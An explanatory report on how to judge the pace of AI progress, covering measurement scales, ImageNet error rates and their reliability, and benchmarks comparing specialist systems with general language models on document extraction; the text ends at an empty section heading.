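# AI capability gains since 2012, from image classifiers and document extraction to general language models, as a reference for judging the pace of progress

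## What the comparison claims and what measuring pace requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) means building computer systems that do work people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Most of the systems that learned from data in 2012 were task-specific models, also called narrow models. Each learned one job from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with their contents or invoices with the total marked, and was useless for any other. The best-known systems of 2026 are general language models. Companies train these on broad text, and often on images, and the models can then take on new tasks from written instructions, without separate training for each. One such model can read an invoice, translate it and write the software that files it.

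People often judge the pace of AI progress by comparing old systems with new ones, and they reach opposite conclusions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd observed in spring 2026 that most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley were debating whether progress was exponential or faster than exponential.

Optimists and alarmists both argue that progress is accelerating, since AI could barely label photographs in 2012 and now writes software. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay of June 2024, draws a similar contrast, saying that a decade before OpenAI's GPT-4, models "could barely identify simple images of cats and dogs". But the essay does not conclude that progress is speeding up. It extrapolates straight lines to forecast about as big a jump in the four years after GPT-4 as in the four years before.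 Others do conclude that progress is accelerating. The data-visualisation group Globaia wrote in late 2026 that capability was "accelerating faster than any prior general-purpose technology on record", and Mollick (2026) wrote in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that "We are living in an exponential".

The rival argument is that the big jumps are behind us, so AI will level off. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved because their makers enlarged the models and trained them on more text, and that this approach began to yield less at some point after GPT-4. *Tech Trends 2026 update* (2026) argues from the general rule that fast improvement always slows eventually. Obegi (2026) wrote in February that the intelligence of AI agents "will likely not improve much more". According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026),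 a Stanford panel made a narrower point in November, that developers are running short of good data for ever-larger models, which also cost too much to build. But the panel expects better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase, which leaves the pace of progress open.

Personal impressions can't settle how fast AI is progressing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents needed another decade to work properly. Two months later, he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The agents had improved in those two months, but presumably by much less than the decade of progress he had said they needed.

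The ten dated milestones below are for orientation only. The mathematics scores and the descriptions of the GPT models draw on Situational Awareness, the row for late 2025 draws on 80,000 Hours, and the rows for 2026 draw on Todd, Mollick and Globaia.

| Date | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | A neural network wins the ImageNet photo-labelling contest by a wide margin |
| 2017 | Transformer | Google researchers publish the network design behind later language models |
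| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Strings together a few plausible sentences; struggles to count to five |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Does simple jobs after a few examples, such as correcting grammar |
| Mid-2022 | Best models on MATH | Solve about 50% of a set of school competition problems, up from about 5% in 2021 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Writes and debugs code; beats most high-school students on standard exams |
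| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI releases the first public reasoning model, trained to work through steps before answering |
| Late 2025 | Coding agents | Write much of the code for at least one leading programmer |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Shows dramatic hacking ability; by now AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person 17 hours |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Scores 174 on a capability index on which GPT-4 scored 122 |

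### Levels, rates and changes of rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark score gives a system's level of performance at some date. The rate of progress is the change in level per year. Acceleration is an increase in that rate, and a plateau is a lasting fall in the rate to near zero. These terms have no definite meaning without a stated scale for the level.

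The photographs-to-software argument bases a claim of acceleration on only two levels of capability. A driver who is 300 kilometres from home after four hours has averaged 75 kilometres an hour, but telling whether the car is now speeding up or slowing down takes at least one more reading along the way. Globaia's headline figures have the same gap. They rise from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, which is 52 points in 44 months, or about 14 a year on average. The rise could have been steady, or it could have been fastest early or late in the period. Globaia also leaves open whether November's leap will prove isolated or the first of several, which fits poorly with its own headline.

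The levelling-off argument has a different flaw, which is to treat a falling rate of progress as a rate of zero. Progress can slow for years and still add up to large gains. It can also speed up again when a new method arrives, as it already has once. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which is sympathetic to the idea of a coming plateau, notes that many researchers thought capabilities were flattening before training for reasoning set off a second wave of gains.

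### What kind of ruler

Even with many measurements, a claim that the pace of progress has changed requires a scale with equal intervals. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) is the source of the standard vocabulary for types of scale. Stevens, a psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as how loud a tone seems. He argued that there are several types of measurement, distinguished by which mathematical changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

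An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens gave the hardness of minerals and the grading of leather as examples. Places in a race are also ordinal, since they show who beat whom but not by how much. You could relabel first, second and third as 1, 10 and 11 and lose nothing, because any labels that keep the order work equally well.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or calendar dates, equal steps stand for equal amounts. The zero is a convention, so the scale can be shifted as well as stretched, and the permitted changes are those of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Length and weight are measured on ratio scales, which also have a true zero, so the only permitted change is a change of unit, x′ = ax.

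If three days are at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, the second rise is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the same days are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees, so the rises are 18 and 36, and the second is still twice the first. This always works, because the shift b cancels when you subtract and the stretch a multiplies every gap equally. So it warmed up faster the second time on either scale, but the temperature doubled each time only in Celsius. Exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage, so claims about it need a ratio scale. On an ordinal scale you can't even compare gaps, because some order-preserving relabelling will make the second gap the smaller one.

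According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the AI company Anthropic has a safety policy with a threshold that depends partly on whether capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Applying that test requires measuring capabilities on at least an interval scale.

A benchmark score is on a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, since 60 right answers are twice 30. But people mostly care about the ability behind the answers, and Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that the score may be good only for ranking that ability. There is also little theory to draw on. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found few attempts to formalize the measurement of AI.

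Statisticians have criticised Stevens's scheme for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who apply it today overlook the old criticisms and much of modern data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal scores, though strictly against the rules, often gives useful results. That seems a fair defence of averages, but it does little to support claims about speed. If successive gains shrink on one scale and grow on another, and you have no reason to prefer either scale, you do not know whether progress is slowing.

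### One set of scores, several speeds

Suppose a company tests its invoice reader on the same benchmark once a year, and the scores over four years are 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75%. Error is the share of invoices the system gets wrong. The odds of success are the number of invoices it gets right for each one it gets wrong.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Error | Odds of success | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
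| 1 | 50% | | 50% | 1 | |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 25% | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 12.5% | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25 | 6.25% | 15 | 8 |

Progress slows sharply when measured in percentage points gained. It is steady when measured by the percentage cut in errors, because the error rate halves every year. It accelerates when measured by the odds of a correct answer, which rise by 2, then 4, then 8.

All of these columns hold the same information, since you can work out any one from any other. After n years the score is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, the error is 1/2ⁿ and the odds are 2ⁿ − 1. Statisticians often prefer the logarithm of the odds, which here runs 0, 1.10, 1.95, 2.71. Its steps are 1.10, 0.85 and 0.76, and they settle towards 0.69, so on that scale progress slows a little at first and then holds steady.

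Each reading of the scores answers a practical question. A clerk who checks every invoice by hand cares how many need fixing. Per hundred invoices, the new version saves the clerk 25 corrections in the second year, 12.5 in the third and about six in the fourth, so each upgrade saves half as much work as the one before. A manager who wants to leave the system running unattended needs to know how many invoices it processes, on average, before its first mistake. If mistakes are independent, that number equals the odds, which rise from 1 to 3, then 7, then 15. The clerk and the manager can therefore disagree about whether progress is slowing, based on the same four scores, and each be right for their own purpose.

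### Four tests for a record

A record of AI progress has to pass four tests to support either everyday argument, and most of the evidence people cite fails at least one.

Measuring pace requires measuring the same thing throughout. This is difficult because most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The best systems then score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, and researchers move on to harder tests. A comparison that starts with photographs and ends with software therefore measures different abilities at each end, and the size of the jump depends on how one weighs labelling a cat against fixing a program. Two measures can also disagree about the same pair of models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3,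 which had roughly equal pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that difference comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and pretraining loss does not capture its effect.

The scale also needs steps that mean something, and percentages can mislead in both directions. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) criticizes an exponential curve that Mollick drew through scores on GDPval, a benchmark that compares models' work with that of human experts. It reasonably points out that if the curve held, AI would beat the experts 110% of the time by the summer. Its argument that S-shaped score curves are evidence of AI itself improving more slowly is much weaker. Any score with a maximum of 100% has to rise more slowly as it gets close, however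 fast the models are improving, so a flattening curve can show that a test is saturated without showing that ability has reached a plateau.

Milestones should be chosen in advance, because in hindsight it is tempting to keep the ones that suit the story. Those in the table above were chosen in hindsight. The table has more than six years between AlexNet and GPT-2 and seven months between its last two rows, which makes progress appear to speed up sharply. Adding the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol and dropping a row from 2025 or 2026 would make the pace look much steadier. The starting date is also a choice. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, remark that people usually describe a long preamble followed by a revolution from about 2012, and they doubt that benchmark curves can settle what kind of change the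 recent acceleration is.

Finally, telling one curve from another requires enough data points. The GDPval curve had five, and almost any line that bends upwards will pass near five points. A single new model adds very little, so Todd would not call an acceleration based on Mythos, even though it looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. Even fifteen points may be too few. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had fitted an exponential very closely to the length of task that leading models can complete half the time. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to fifteen of those models and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. Each curve fits well by its own standard, partly because METR measured the gaps between curve and data on a logarithmic scale, while Ge and colleagues measured them in plain time. Ge and colleagues concede that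 the data alone cannot rule out either shape. Newer models have since made an early levelling-off look less likely. Mollick counts eight doublings between GPT-4's release and the end of the series in 2026, when METR said it could no longer measure the best models accurately with its current methods.

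## Test scores of image classifiers, 2012 to 2017

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, ran from 2010 to 2017, in the years of task-specific models. From 2012 onwards, every team used the same categories and labelled the same test photographs, so the scores from those years measure the same thing.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they collected photographs for the challenge from Flickr and image search engines and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. Each photograph had one label from a list of 1,000 categories, including "red fox", "water bottle" and 120 breeds of dog. Teams trained their systems on about 1.28 million labelled photographs and could check their progress on another 50,000. The organisers scored each system on 100,000 test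 photographs whose labels they kept secret.

The score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a system's five guesses matched the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and nothing in the photograph shows which of the two the label names. Counting only the first guess ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

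### AlexNet

The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed. A program used fixed rules to measure the edges and textures in each patch of a photograph and summarised them as a long list of numbers. It then passed the list to a fairly simple classifier, which was the only part that learned from the labels.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. AlexNet is a convolutional neural network that learned every step from the raw pixels. Its first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the photograph, and each filter responds strongly to a certain pattern, such as an edge at some angle. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, so it can detect combinations of edges. After several more layers, the network produces a score for each of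 the 1,000 categories. The filters start out random. After each batch of training photographs, the training program slightly adjusts the network's 60 million numbers in the direction that would have brought the scores closer to the labels.

The team ran all this on graphics processors, which do many small calculations at once. They also switched off a random part of the network at each training step, a method called dropout, which makes it harder for a network to memorise individual photographs.

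AlexNet's error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The 15.3% version had trained on extra photographs, but the version trained only on the contest's data still had an error of 16.4%. The gap is too large to be luck, which can shift a score by only about half a point with 100,000 test photographs.

The older methods had stopped improving. The 2011 winner had an error of 25.8%, so without AlexNet the best score would have got slightly worse in 2012. The organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds that year, which probably made the test harder. Someone who looked only at the older methods could have wrongly concluded that image recognition as a whole had plateaued. Most teams switched to convolutional networks within a year, and by 2014 all the top ones had.

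### The winning scores

The errors up to 2014 in the table below come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only systems trained on the contest's own data. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported the 2015 figure for their network, ResNet. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) describes the last winner, SENet, and reports an error of 2.251%, about 25% lower than the year before. This implies a 2016 error of about 3.0%. The last three columns are calculated from these errors.

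| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of errors removed | Right answers per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | | 2.5 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% | 5.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% | 7.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% | 14 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% | 27 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | about 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% | 32 |
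| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 43 |

Yearly progress in points peaked in 2012 and had slowed to less than a point a year by the end. The share of errors removed was largest in 2014 and 2015. The number of right answers per error rose by 2.2 with AlexNet, the second-smallest gain in the series, and by about 11 with SENet, the second-largest. So even with a stable test and a score for every year, it is unclear whether progress was speeding up overall.

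On all three measures, progress sped up in 2012 and 2014, slowed sharply in 2016 and picked up a little in 2017. The gains were also large on all three. From 2012 to 2017 the winners removed about a third of the remaining errors each year on average, which halved the error rate roughly every 21 months.

The slowdown in 2016 may have come from the test rather than the systems. Russakovsky and colleagues examined GoogLeNet's errors on 1,500 test photographs and attributed 24 of them to pictures that contained several of the categories, usually many more than five, with little sign of which one the label meant. Another five photographs had the wrong label. Together these make up nearly 2% of the sample, and no system, however capable, would reliably classify them correctly. The winning error in 2017 was 2.25%, so there was very little left to gain.

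### The human score

People often call these systems superhuman, on the strength of a human error rate of about 5%. That figure comes from one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked for up to five labels. One person practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the best system in 2014, got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. Another person practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8% of those wrong. The difference between the two people was much larger than the difference between GoogLeNet and the better one.

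In February 2015 He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94%, in a paper whose title claimed they had surpassed human-level performance. But the human score came from one person labelling 1,500 photographs and had a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so a lead of less than 0.2 points didn't show that the model was better. Later that year, ResNet's error of 3.57% was clearly lower than that person's.

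"Superhuman" meant that a system had learned this list of 1,000 categories better than a person with a little practice. About 37% of the first person's errors were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog. Another 24% happened because the person did not realise that the right category was on the list, and 5% because the 13 examples didn't show enough variety. So about two thirds of the errors came from not knowing the categories well enough, and more practice would have removed many of them. GoogLeNet, by contrast, often missed small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and had trouble with colour filters, drawings and toys. The person made no errors on small objects, drawings or toys. Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

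### New photographs

Researchers had tuned systems against the same photographs for years, so they had reason to worry that scores were rising only because the systems had adapted to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new version of the test. They gathered new photographs from Flickr, from about the same period as the originals, gave online workers nearly the same instructions, and kept 10,000 pictures. They then ran more than 60 models on both sets. For the old set, they used the 50,000 photographs with public labels, because most researchers had tuned their models on those. They mainly counted only the first guess, which is a much harder standard than allowing five. On the old set, the best model got 96% right with five guesses and 83% with one.

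Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the top model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When allowed five guesses per photograph, the top model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the contest. But the ranking hardly changed. The top model dropped to third, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

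The newest models lost slightly less on the new test than older ones did, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This is good evidence that the progress was real. If the models had merely adapted to the old photographs, the newest would probably have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning.

The figure of 1.1 depends on measuring gains in percentage points. Going from AlexNet to the top model removed 61% of the errors on the old test but only 50% on the new one. Harder photographs could produce the same pattern, so this is not a reason to worry again about adaptation. But the new test is stronger evidence for the order of the models than for how fast they improved.

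The new photographs were probably harder. Recht and colleagues had recorded the share of workers who agreed that each photograph showed its category, and they used these shares to make three versions of the test. Compared with their original results, models scored 2.1 points higher on the photographs with the highest agreement, 3.2 points lower on photographs with at least 70% agreement, and 11.8 points lower on a set chosen to match the agreement in the original test. All three versions had correct labels and came from the same pool, yet the choice between them changed scores by about as much as all the progress in convolutional networks after AlexNet.

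In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that noisy ratings had helped make the matched version so hard. Only about ten workers had rated each photograph, and the pool of Flickr candidates was worse on average than ImageNet, so a candidate's high rating was often due to chance. When 40 workers rated each photograph again, average agreement was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

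A statement like "this model is 83% accurate" therefore means little unless it names the exact test. The ranking of the models was much more stable, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one model is than another.

### New labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, kept the original photographs but replaced the labels. The original workers had judged one proposed label at a time, so they could accept "quill" for a photograph of a feather boa if nobody suggested "feather boa". Many photographs also have more than one good label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for over 70% of photographs, people accepted another label at least half as often as they accepted the official one.

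To get better labels, Beyer and colleagues collected suggestions from six varied models for the roughly 25,000 photographs on which the models did not all agree with the official label. Five people looked at each photograph with up to eight suggested labels at a time and marked every label that applied. The researchers also dropped 3,163 photographs that ended up with no acceptable label. A model's first guess now counted as right if it matched any of the photograph's accepted labels.

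| | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| Noisy Student (2019) | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a smaller version of the 2015 winner, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the original labels and the new ones. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, a Google model, it rose by 12.3 points on the original labels but only 7.6 on the new ones. The first step removed 45% of errors on the original labels and 54% on the new ones, while the second removed 51% and 45%. So the official scores, which use the original labels, overstated the later progress by both measures.

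Some of the later gains came from learning patterns in how the images were labelled. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own categories. A model that picked at random among the right answers would match the official label about 30% of the time, yet the best models matched it 71% of the time. Recht and colleagues had copied the labelling process when they built their new test, so the same patterns would probably have raised scores there too. That may be why they did not see the gains shrink, though their models were also older on average.

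Noisy Student also agreed with the new human judgments slightly more often than the original labels did. The benchmark was clearly saturated, since its labels can't properly measure a model that is more accurate than they are. But the models were still improving. When Beyer and colleagues asked people to review the models' remaining mistakes, the better models had made fewer clear ones.

### A general model takes the test

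Researchers still quote ImageNet scores in 2026, and the original labels now look even less accurate. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to recheck the 50,000 public photographs. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs contained objects from several categories.

They also tested recent models. On the original labels, EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's categories, got 91.3% right with its first guess. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 got 72.5%, about the same as VGG-16, a specialist network from 2014. The new labels raised GPT-5.4's score to 77.6% and left EVA-02's almost unchanged, so bad labels explain only part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to training, since a specialist model learns exactly what each category covers from over a million examples.

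General models did have some advantages. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each object and showed it alone, accuracy fell by 15.7 points for Gemma 4, a general model from Google, and by 33.5 points for EVA-02.

The ImageNet record is strong evidence of fast progress at one well-defined job. But ImageNet doesn't test the other jobs GPT-5.4 can do, so the model's score doesn't mean that AI in 2026 is about where it was in 2014. For the same reason, ImageNet scores can't show whether AI as a whole sped up or slowed down once general models arrived.

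## Document extraction: specialist systems and general models on the same tasks

Document extraction means turning a document into named fields such as date, supplier and total. It is a good task for comparing specialist systems with general models because many companies need it. They bought task-specific systems for it in the 2010s, and general language models can now do the same work. Few people need the ImageNet task, sorting photographs into 1,000 fixed categories, on which GPT-5.4 did worse than specialist networks.

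### Scoring an invoice

Suppose a paper merchant sends an invoice, and the accounts department wants ten fields from it.

| Field | On the invoice | System's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Hartley Paper Ltd | Hartley Paper Ltd |
| Invoice number | 4471 | 4471 |
| Invoice date | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Due date | 2 April 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| Order number | PO-118 | (blank) |
| Currency | GBP | GBP |
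| Net amount | 1,500.00 | 1,500.00 |
| Tax rate | 20% | 20% |
| Tax | 300.00 | 300.00 |
| Total | 1,800.00 | 1,800.00 |

The system got eight of the ten fields right. It left the order number blank and gave the delivery date as the due date. Precision is the share of the system's entries that are right, which is 8 out of 9, or 88.9%. Recall is the share of the wanted fields that the system got right, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

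F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84.2%

A quicker way to get the same number is to divide twice the number of correct entries by the number of entries made plus the number wanted, which gives 16/19.

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A system that returned the correct total and nothing else would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but the F1 score is 18%, which better reflects how useful the system would be.

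This invoice, extracted with an F1 of 84%, still needs checking before anyone pays it. Some researchers therefore also report the share of documents with no errors, which is a much harder standard. If a system gets each of ten fields right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it extracts about 82% of invoices without errors. At 95% accuracy per field, the share falls to about 60%.

### Specialists, from templates to page images

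Early systems mostly relied on templates, several of which are described in *CloudScan* (Palm, Winther and Laws, 2017). Someone marked the fields on a sample invoice from each supplier, and the program stored each field's position and the keywords near it. The program then matched each new invoice to a template, for instance by its address, and used the stored positions and keywords to find the fields. This works for regular suppliers, but each new layout needs a new template, so a company with thousands of suppliers needs thousands of templates.

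Another line of research aimed to find names in ordinary text. In 2016 Guillaume Lample and colleagues published a neural tagger that used the words in a sentence and the letters within each word to choose the most plausible sequence of tags for the whole sentence. Google's BERT, which followed in 2018, first learned from unlabelled text by filling in hidden words. Developers then fine-tuned it, which meant training it further on labelled examples of their particular task. The usual test for such taggers is CoNLL-2003, a set of news sentences in which systems must mark people, places, organisations and miscellaneous names. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists an F1 of 91.7% for a BERT tagger.

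CloudScan, a commercial system from Tradeshift, applied tagging to invoices. Its neural version read the words in order, along with details such as each word's position on the page and whether it looked like a date or an amount. It then tagged each word as the beginning of a field, the continuation of one, or neither. A final step picked the best candidates and checked whether the amounts added up.

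Tradeshift's labels took little extra work to collect, because customers corrected the system's mistakes during their normal work and a program matched each corrected value to words on the page. This produced labels for 326,471 invoices from 8,911 senders. Averaged over eight fields, the neural network had an F1 of 89.1% when the training data could include invoices from the same sender, and 84.0% on invoices from new senders. Tradeshift's existing, simpler classifier got 88.7% and 78.8%, so the neural network helped mainly with unfamiliar layouts. Even perfect tagging would have scored only 92.5%, because of errors in character recognition and customers' entries that differed from the invoice.

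Reading a document's words in order loses some of its layout. *Chargrid* (2018) preserved the layout by turning each page into a grid that recorded which character was at each point. A convolutional network, the kind that had won the ImageNet contest, could then process the grid much as it would a photograph.

Researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities added page layout to BERT in *LayoutLM* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019). They gave the network the coordinates of each word's box, so that it could learn, for example, that a field's value usually stands to the right of its label or below it. They also added features from the image of each word, which can show bold type or a different font. They trained the network on 11 million scanned pages to fill in hidden words whose positions it was still given, then fine-tuned it on labelled documents.

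Two of the datasets on which Xu and colleagues tested LayoutLM are still in use. SROIE has 626 receipts for training and 347 for testing, each with four fields to extract: company, date, address and total. LayoutLM got an F1 of 95.2%, up from 94.0% for the best earlier result. FUNSD has 149 scanned forms for training and 50 for testing. The task was to label each piece of text as a question, an answer, a heading or something else, and LayoutLM raised the best F1 from 70.7% to 79.3%.

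LayoutLM still depended on separate software to recognise the characters, and mistakes in that step carried through to the result. Donut, introduced by Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021) in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*, removed that step. It used a single network, trained on 11 million scanned pages and 2 million artificial ones to transcribe the text in page images. Fine-tuning then taught it to output only the wanted fields, with a mark at the beginning and end of each. Donut sorted documents into 16 types with 95.3% accuracy, about the same as LayoutLM's successor, in half the time.

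The 2022 version, LayoutLMv3, still used a separate character recognition step but linked the words and the page image more closely. *Document AI* (2023) explains that training hid parts of both the text and the image, and the network had to restore them. For each word, it also had to judge whether the matching patch of the image was hidden.

### General models on the specialists' ground

A general model is given the same documents with written instructions instead of being fine-tuned. On CoNLL-2003, its score depends heavily on how researchers prompt it. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* lists 90.0% for GPT-NER, a method of prompting OpenAI's 2020 general model, GPT-3. That is close to the BERT tagger's score. But *DE-NER* (2026) reports 70.6% for the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo with a plain prompt, and 75.5% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 scored 91% on people, 59% on organisations and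 21% on miscellaneous names. A fine-tuned tagger is trained on thousands of sentences that show what the annotators counted as miscellaneous, while a prompted model gets little guidance on this.

Results on receipts are similar. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested five open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor, on the text of the SROIE test receipts. The prompt named the four fields and the output format. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B returned the exact value for 69% of fields with no examples and 77% with three. Meta's Llama 3 8B went from 39% with no examples to 71% with one and 79% with two. Much of Llama's gain from the first example came from using the expected field names. It returned 65% of those names without an example and nearly all of them with one.

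LayoutLM's 95% on these receipts is clearly better than the results of the models in Anvari's test. But those models were small, came out in 2024 or earlier, and received only the text, without the layout, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best general models of 2026 would do.

Specialist models did much worse when they had few labelled documents to train on. *Problem Solved?* (Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst, 2025) compared them with general models on registration forms with six fields. LayoutLMv3, trained on ten labelled forms with 300 more for validation, scored an F1 of 60% on forms with a familiar layout and 19% on forms with a new one. OpenAI's GPT-4o was given page images and a prompt with the field names and formats, but no examples, and scored 90% on both. Given text instead of images, it scored 80% on the familiar layout and 79% on the new one. A test run cost $4.76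 with images and $0.40 with text.

A small model fine-tuned on thousands of labelled documents can beat a much larger general model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study at the insurer John Hancock, fine-tuned small open models on 2,998 artificial bank checks and tested them on another 750. Every model was given the same prompt, which named four fields (payee, amount, date and bank), gave their formats, and asked for a blank wherever a field was unreadable. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored an F1 of 92.8% at an estimated 2.5 cents per check. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters scored 98.5%.

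That gap of under six points makes a large difference to the person reviewing the output. GPT-5 got all four fields right on 42% of checks, compared with 89% for the fine-tuned model. Many of the errors were in dates, because the commercial models tended to return other dates printed on the check as well. Five attempts to fix this with more detailed prompts raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on dates only from about 79% to 81%.

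Patel and colleagues also tested models on insurance applications with 36 fields. Fine-tuned Qwen models got 93% of fields right and GPT-4.1 got 77%. Nearly all of that difference seems to come from nine checkbox fields, where a fine-tuned model with only half a billion parameters got 99% right and GPT-4.1 got 48%. The two were about equal on ordinary text fields.

| Task | Labelled documents for the specialist | Specialist's score | Prompted general model's score |
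|---|---|---|---|
| Registration forms, familiar layout | 10, plus 300 for validation | LayoutLMv3: 60% | GPT-4o: 90% |
| SROIE receipts | 626 | LayoutLM: 95% | Llama 3 8B, two examples: 79% |
| Bank checks | 2,998 | Tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 98.5% | GPT-5: 92.8% |
| Insurance applications | 4,000 | Tuned Qwen2.5-VL: 93% | GPT-4.1: 77% |

The general model outperforms the specialist systems only where labelled examples are scarce. The four rows cover different models and slightly different measures, so they can't establish how many labelled examples a specialist needs to do better than the general model. Labelled examples probably gave specialists the same advantage on ImageNet.

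The winners in the last two rows also differ from the narrow models of 2017. Qwen2.5-VL is a general model that can read images, and before any fine-tuning it got 92.1% on the checks, almost the same as GPT-5. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) shows even more clearly what fine-tuning adds. On medical text, two fine-tuned BERT models had an F1 of about 84%, while the best of nine general models got 34% from a prompt. After fine-tuning, the eight general models with at least 13 billion parameters all beat both BERT models. So even where specialists still win, the best way to build one is often to fine-tune a general model.

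Very small models can be enough for extraction tasks. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion parameters achieved an F1 of 94.8% when extracting merchant details from financial transactions, compared with 96.8% for one ten times its size.

The performance of prompted models varies a lot between tasks. A Qwen2.5 vision model scored 89% on Colakoglu and colleagues' registration forms. In *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), a model from the same family tied for first place on a public-sector task with an F1 of 51%.

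### Copying out whole pages

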